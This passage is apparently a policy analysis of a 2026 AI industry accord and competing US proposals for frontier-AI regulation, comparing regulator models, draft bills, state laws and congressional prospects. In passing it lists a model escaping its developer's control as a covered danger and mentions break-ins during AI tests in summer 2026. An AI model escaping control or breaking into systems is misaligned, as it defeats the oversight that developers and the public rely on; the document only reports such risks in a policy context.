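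Another reason for doubt is that the administration may be slow to penalise signatories it is close to. Huang advises Trump on AI. When Huang resigned from Nvidia over a scandal in November, Trump lobbied the board directly, and Huang returned 11 days later (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". Zuckerberg, who wrote it, also described it as a start. Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

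### Three models for a regulator

In the summer of 2026, three chief executives had proposed regulators with more power than the accord gives anyone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares their plans, each based partly on an existing institution.

| | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Sam Altman, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
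| Who would run it | A federal agency | A body funded by the industry and overseen by the government | An international forum led by the United States |
| Main power | Block a model's release immediately, from the first day | Review models voluntarily at first, and perhaps later decide which may be sold | Certify countries and companies, and use access to models and markets to make them comply |

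All three call for outsiders to test frontier models before public release and would leave less powerful AI mostly alone. They differ on whether the government should make the final decision.

An aviation-style agency could act fastest against a dangerous model. But aircraft certification relies on tests that engineers have refined over decades, and AI has no equivalent. The FAA has also struggled to keep up with the industry's expertise. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

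Hassabis's body would find experts more easily, because the industry would fund it and could pay them what AI companies pay, as INPO does in nuclear power. Musk, Altman and Nadella all praised the plan. During its voluntary stage, though, a company could decline a review or ignore the result, so the body would have much the same weakness as the accord. American stockbrokers cannot leave FINRA, because the law requires them to belong. Hassabis's body would need a similar law before it could keep a model off the market.

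Altman's forum is the only one of the three designed to reach beyond the United States. Its threat to withhold American models would work on countries that depend on them, but China depends on them much less because it has capable models of its own. The IAEA also cannot punish a country itself. It reports violations to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including China and the United States, can veto a response.

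Critics fear regulatory capture under any of these plans, because a complicated certification process would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers than for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### Bills that could stop a model

Anthropic has privately circulated a draft federal bill in Congress, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review the developers regularly and report any imminent danger of the kinds the bill lists within 72 hours.

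The FRONTIER Act comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to June. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the introduction on 23 July and mentioned an earlier discussion draft, so the June date may refer to the draft. Under the bill, the government would license competing private organisations to verify that developers have adequately reduced catastrophic risks. It could revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier's work proved inadequate in practice.

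Fathom thinks competition would lead verifiers to improve their methods. It could also lead them to be lenient, if developers can choose the least demanding one. The threat of losing a licence discourages this, but the government may not discover that a verifier was careless until a model has done harm. Fathom wants the bill to let officials act earlier, before a catastrophe is imminent.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, released the most far-reaching plan two days after the accord. Her National AI Charter Act is still a framework and has not been introduced as a bill. Every AI company would need a public charter, as national banks do, and would have to renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Executives would certify their compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

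| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | Jayapal's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developers that train very large models and earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research | Frontier developers | All AI companies, though it does not define the term |
| What allows the government to act | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A high-risk system needs approval before release |
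| Who can stop a model | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | The federal government, by refusing approval, or safety inspectors, by ordering a shutdown |

Anthropic based its draft bill on the policy framework it published in June, and the bill's size limits come from that framework. The danger must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

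Suppose evaluators find that an unreleased model could help criminals shut down a regional power grid, causing $400 million in damage and injuring 20 people. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could not block the model because the harm falls below both limits. If the likely damage were $2 billion, the department could ask a judge to block the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to decide whether the risk was catastrophic and imminent. Under Jayapal's framework, the government could refuse to approve the release. Under the accord, the company would still decide whether to release the model.

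Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents disclosed so far caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The draft's test concerns future risk, so the government could act before such a disaster. But it would have to persuade a judge that one was foreseeable, which is difficult when researchers disagree about how to measure a model's dangers.

Anthropic's draft is also weaker than the aviation-style agency Amodei proposed, which could block a model immediately. Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved, because the Commerce Department's export control order shut down its frontier models for 19 days in 2026. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. A court hearing would protect companies from officials with a grudge, but it would also give a dangerous model more time to spread.

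The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers development and internal use as well as release, so it would apply to tests like those that led to the break-ins of summer 2026. It is uncertain whether European law covers such tests.

Jayapal's framework would require companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress, so lawmakers would decide who may compete at the frontier. A chartered company could not run a search engine or a social network, and nobody could own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. Google, Meta and xAI would apparently have to split up. The framework would weaken the large technology companies' hold on AI, but it could also turn a safety decision into a contest between lobbyists. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, supports the framework and compares it with the public terms that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators must meet.

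Other proposals differ mainly in when the government may step in. The pause that Sanders and Casar want would last until a new federal agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to be able to shut down their systems if the homeland security secretary orders it, which the secretary could do only after a system had caused a catastrophic incident. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have independent auditors verify that a model meets federal standards before its release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

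### State laws and the question of overriding them

California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier AI, so Congress must decide whether any federal bill would replace them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

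Neither law gives officials general power to approve models before release. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than ten minutes of Anthropic's sales at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The laws mainly work by making information public or giving it to officials, which the accord does not do.

Anthropic's draft borrows language from California but would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. This seems inconsistent with Amodei's November essay, which favored letting states go further than federal law in most areas. Companies can reasonably complain about having to report one incident under several different rules, but if Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker federal law, developers would have fewer duties than before. Jayapal's framework would let states adopt stricter rules, and Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER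 Act to override only less strict state laws.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Lau and colleagues put the party's majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House from January 2027. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so some of that concern was about electricity and land rather than dangerous models.

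Trump can still veto a bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The party would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, which lets a minority of senators hold up a bill.

The FRONTIER Act is the most obvious candidate for Republican votes because Obernolte helped write it. However, he had not agreed to Trahan's changes by the end of November, and she may proceed without him. Her new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement. It would address more of the danger Amodei described, but it might lose the Republican votes it needs.

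Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because they want to keep control of the subject. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus to help write bills. The states may act first, since Democrats took six more governorships and full control of six more state governments.

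### Whether the accord leads to law or replaces it

The accord could make a law easier to pass by getting companies used to the law's main requirements. Most of the bills rely on outside auditors or evaluators, and companies that have already hired them cannot easily claim that auditing is impossible. Congress could also learn from the accord which auditors did useful work. Even without a statute, a court deciding whether a company had been negligent might ask why the company had not taken precautions that its competitors had publicly called "critical". Cato thinks the accord could become a legal standard in this way, though only after slow litigation.

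AI Central objects that companies involved in writing the standard would already comply with any law based on it, while newcomers would have to pay to catch up. This objection only partly applies to the current bills, because they go well beyond the four layers and Anthropic's draft would exempt companies too small to reach its thresholds for revenue or research spending. The objection would apply much more to a law that merely copied the accord.

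The accord could also delay a law. Companies signed it five weeks before an election in which many voters were worried about AI, and it let Trump point to "tremendous self-policing" (Hindustan Times, *Self-policing, internal checks*). Opponents of a bill can ask Congress to wait until the companies hire their auditors, then until the auditors report, and then until the companies respond. The companies can keep releasing models while Congress waits.

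So far, the accord has not stopped lawmakers from making proposals. Jayapal and Cantwell released their frameworks within about a week of it, and Trahan has since been making the FRONTIER Act stricter. But all three are Democrats, who had little reason to trust a deal brokered by Trump's White House. If the accord delays legislation, it will probably do so by persuading Republicans that they don't need to support any. There is little evidence yet of how Republicans see the accord. Obernolte's hesitation about the new FRONTIER Act could equally come from the bill's treatment of state laws as from the accord.

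The White House commitments of 2023 are a mixed precedent. They were meant to last until regulation was in place. More than three years later, Congress had not passed a law on frontier safety, although California had made safety frameworks mandatory.

The Super Intelligence Force's report should show which way the administration is leaning. If Clayton recommends turning the four layers into law, Trump could sign a modest bill that makes audits compulsory for every frontier developer, including those that never joined the accord. He would be less likely to accept a bill that lets the government block models, since he has resisted anything that would slow development. If the report instead cites the companies' new auditors as proof that self-policing works, supporters of a stronger law will probably need enough Republican votes to override his veto.
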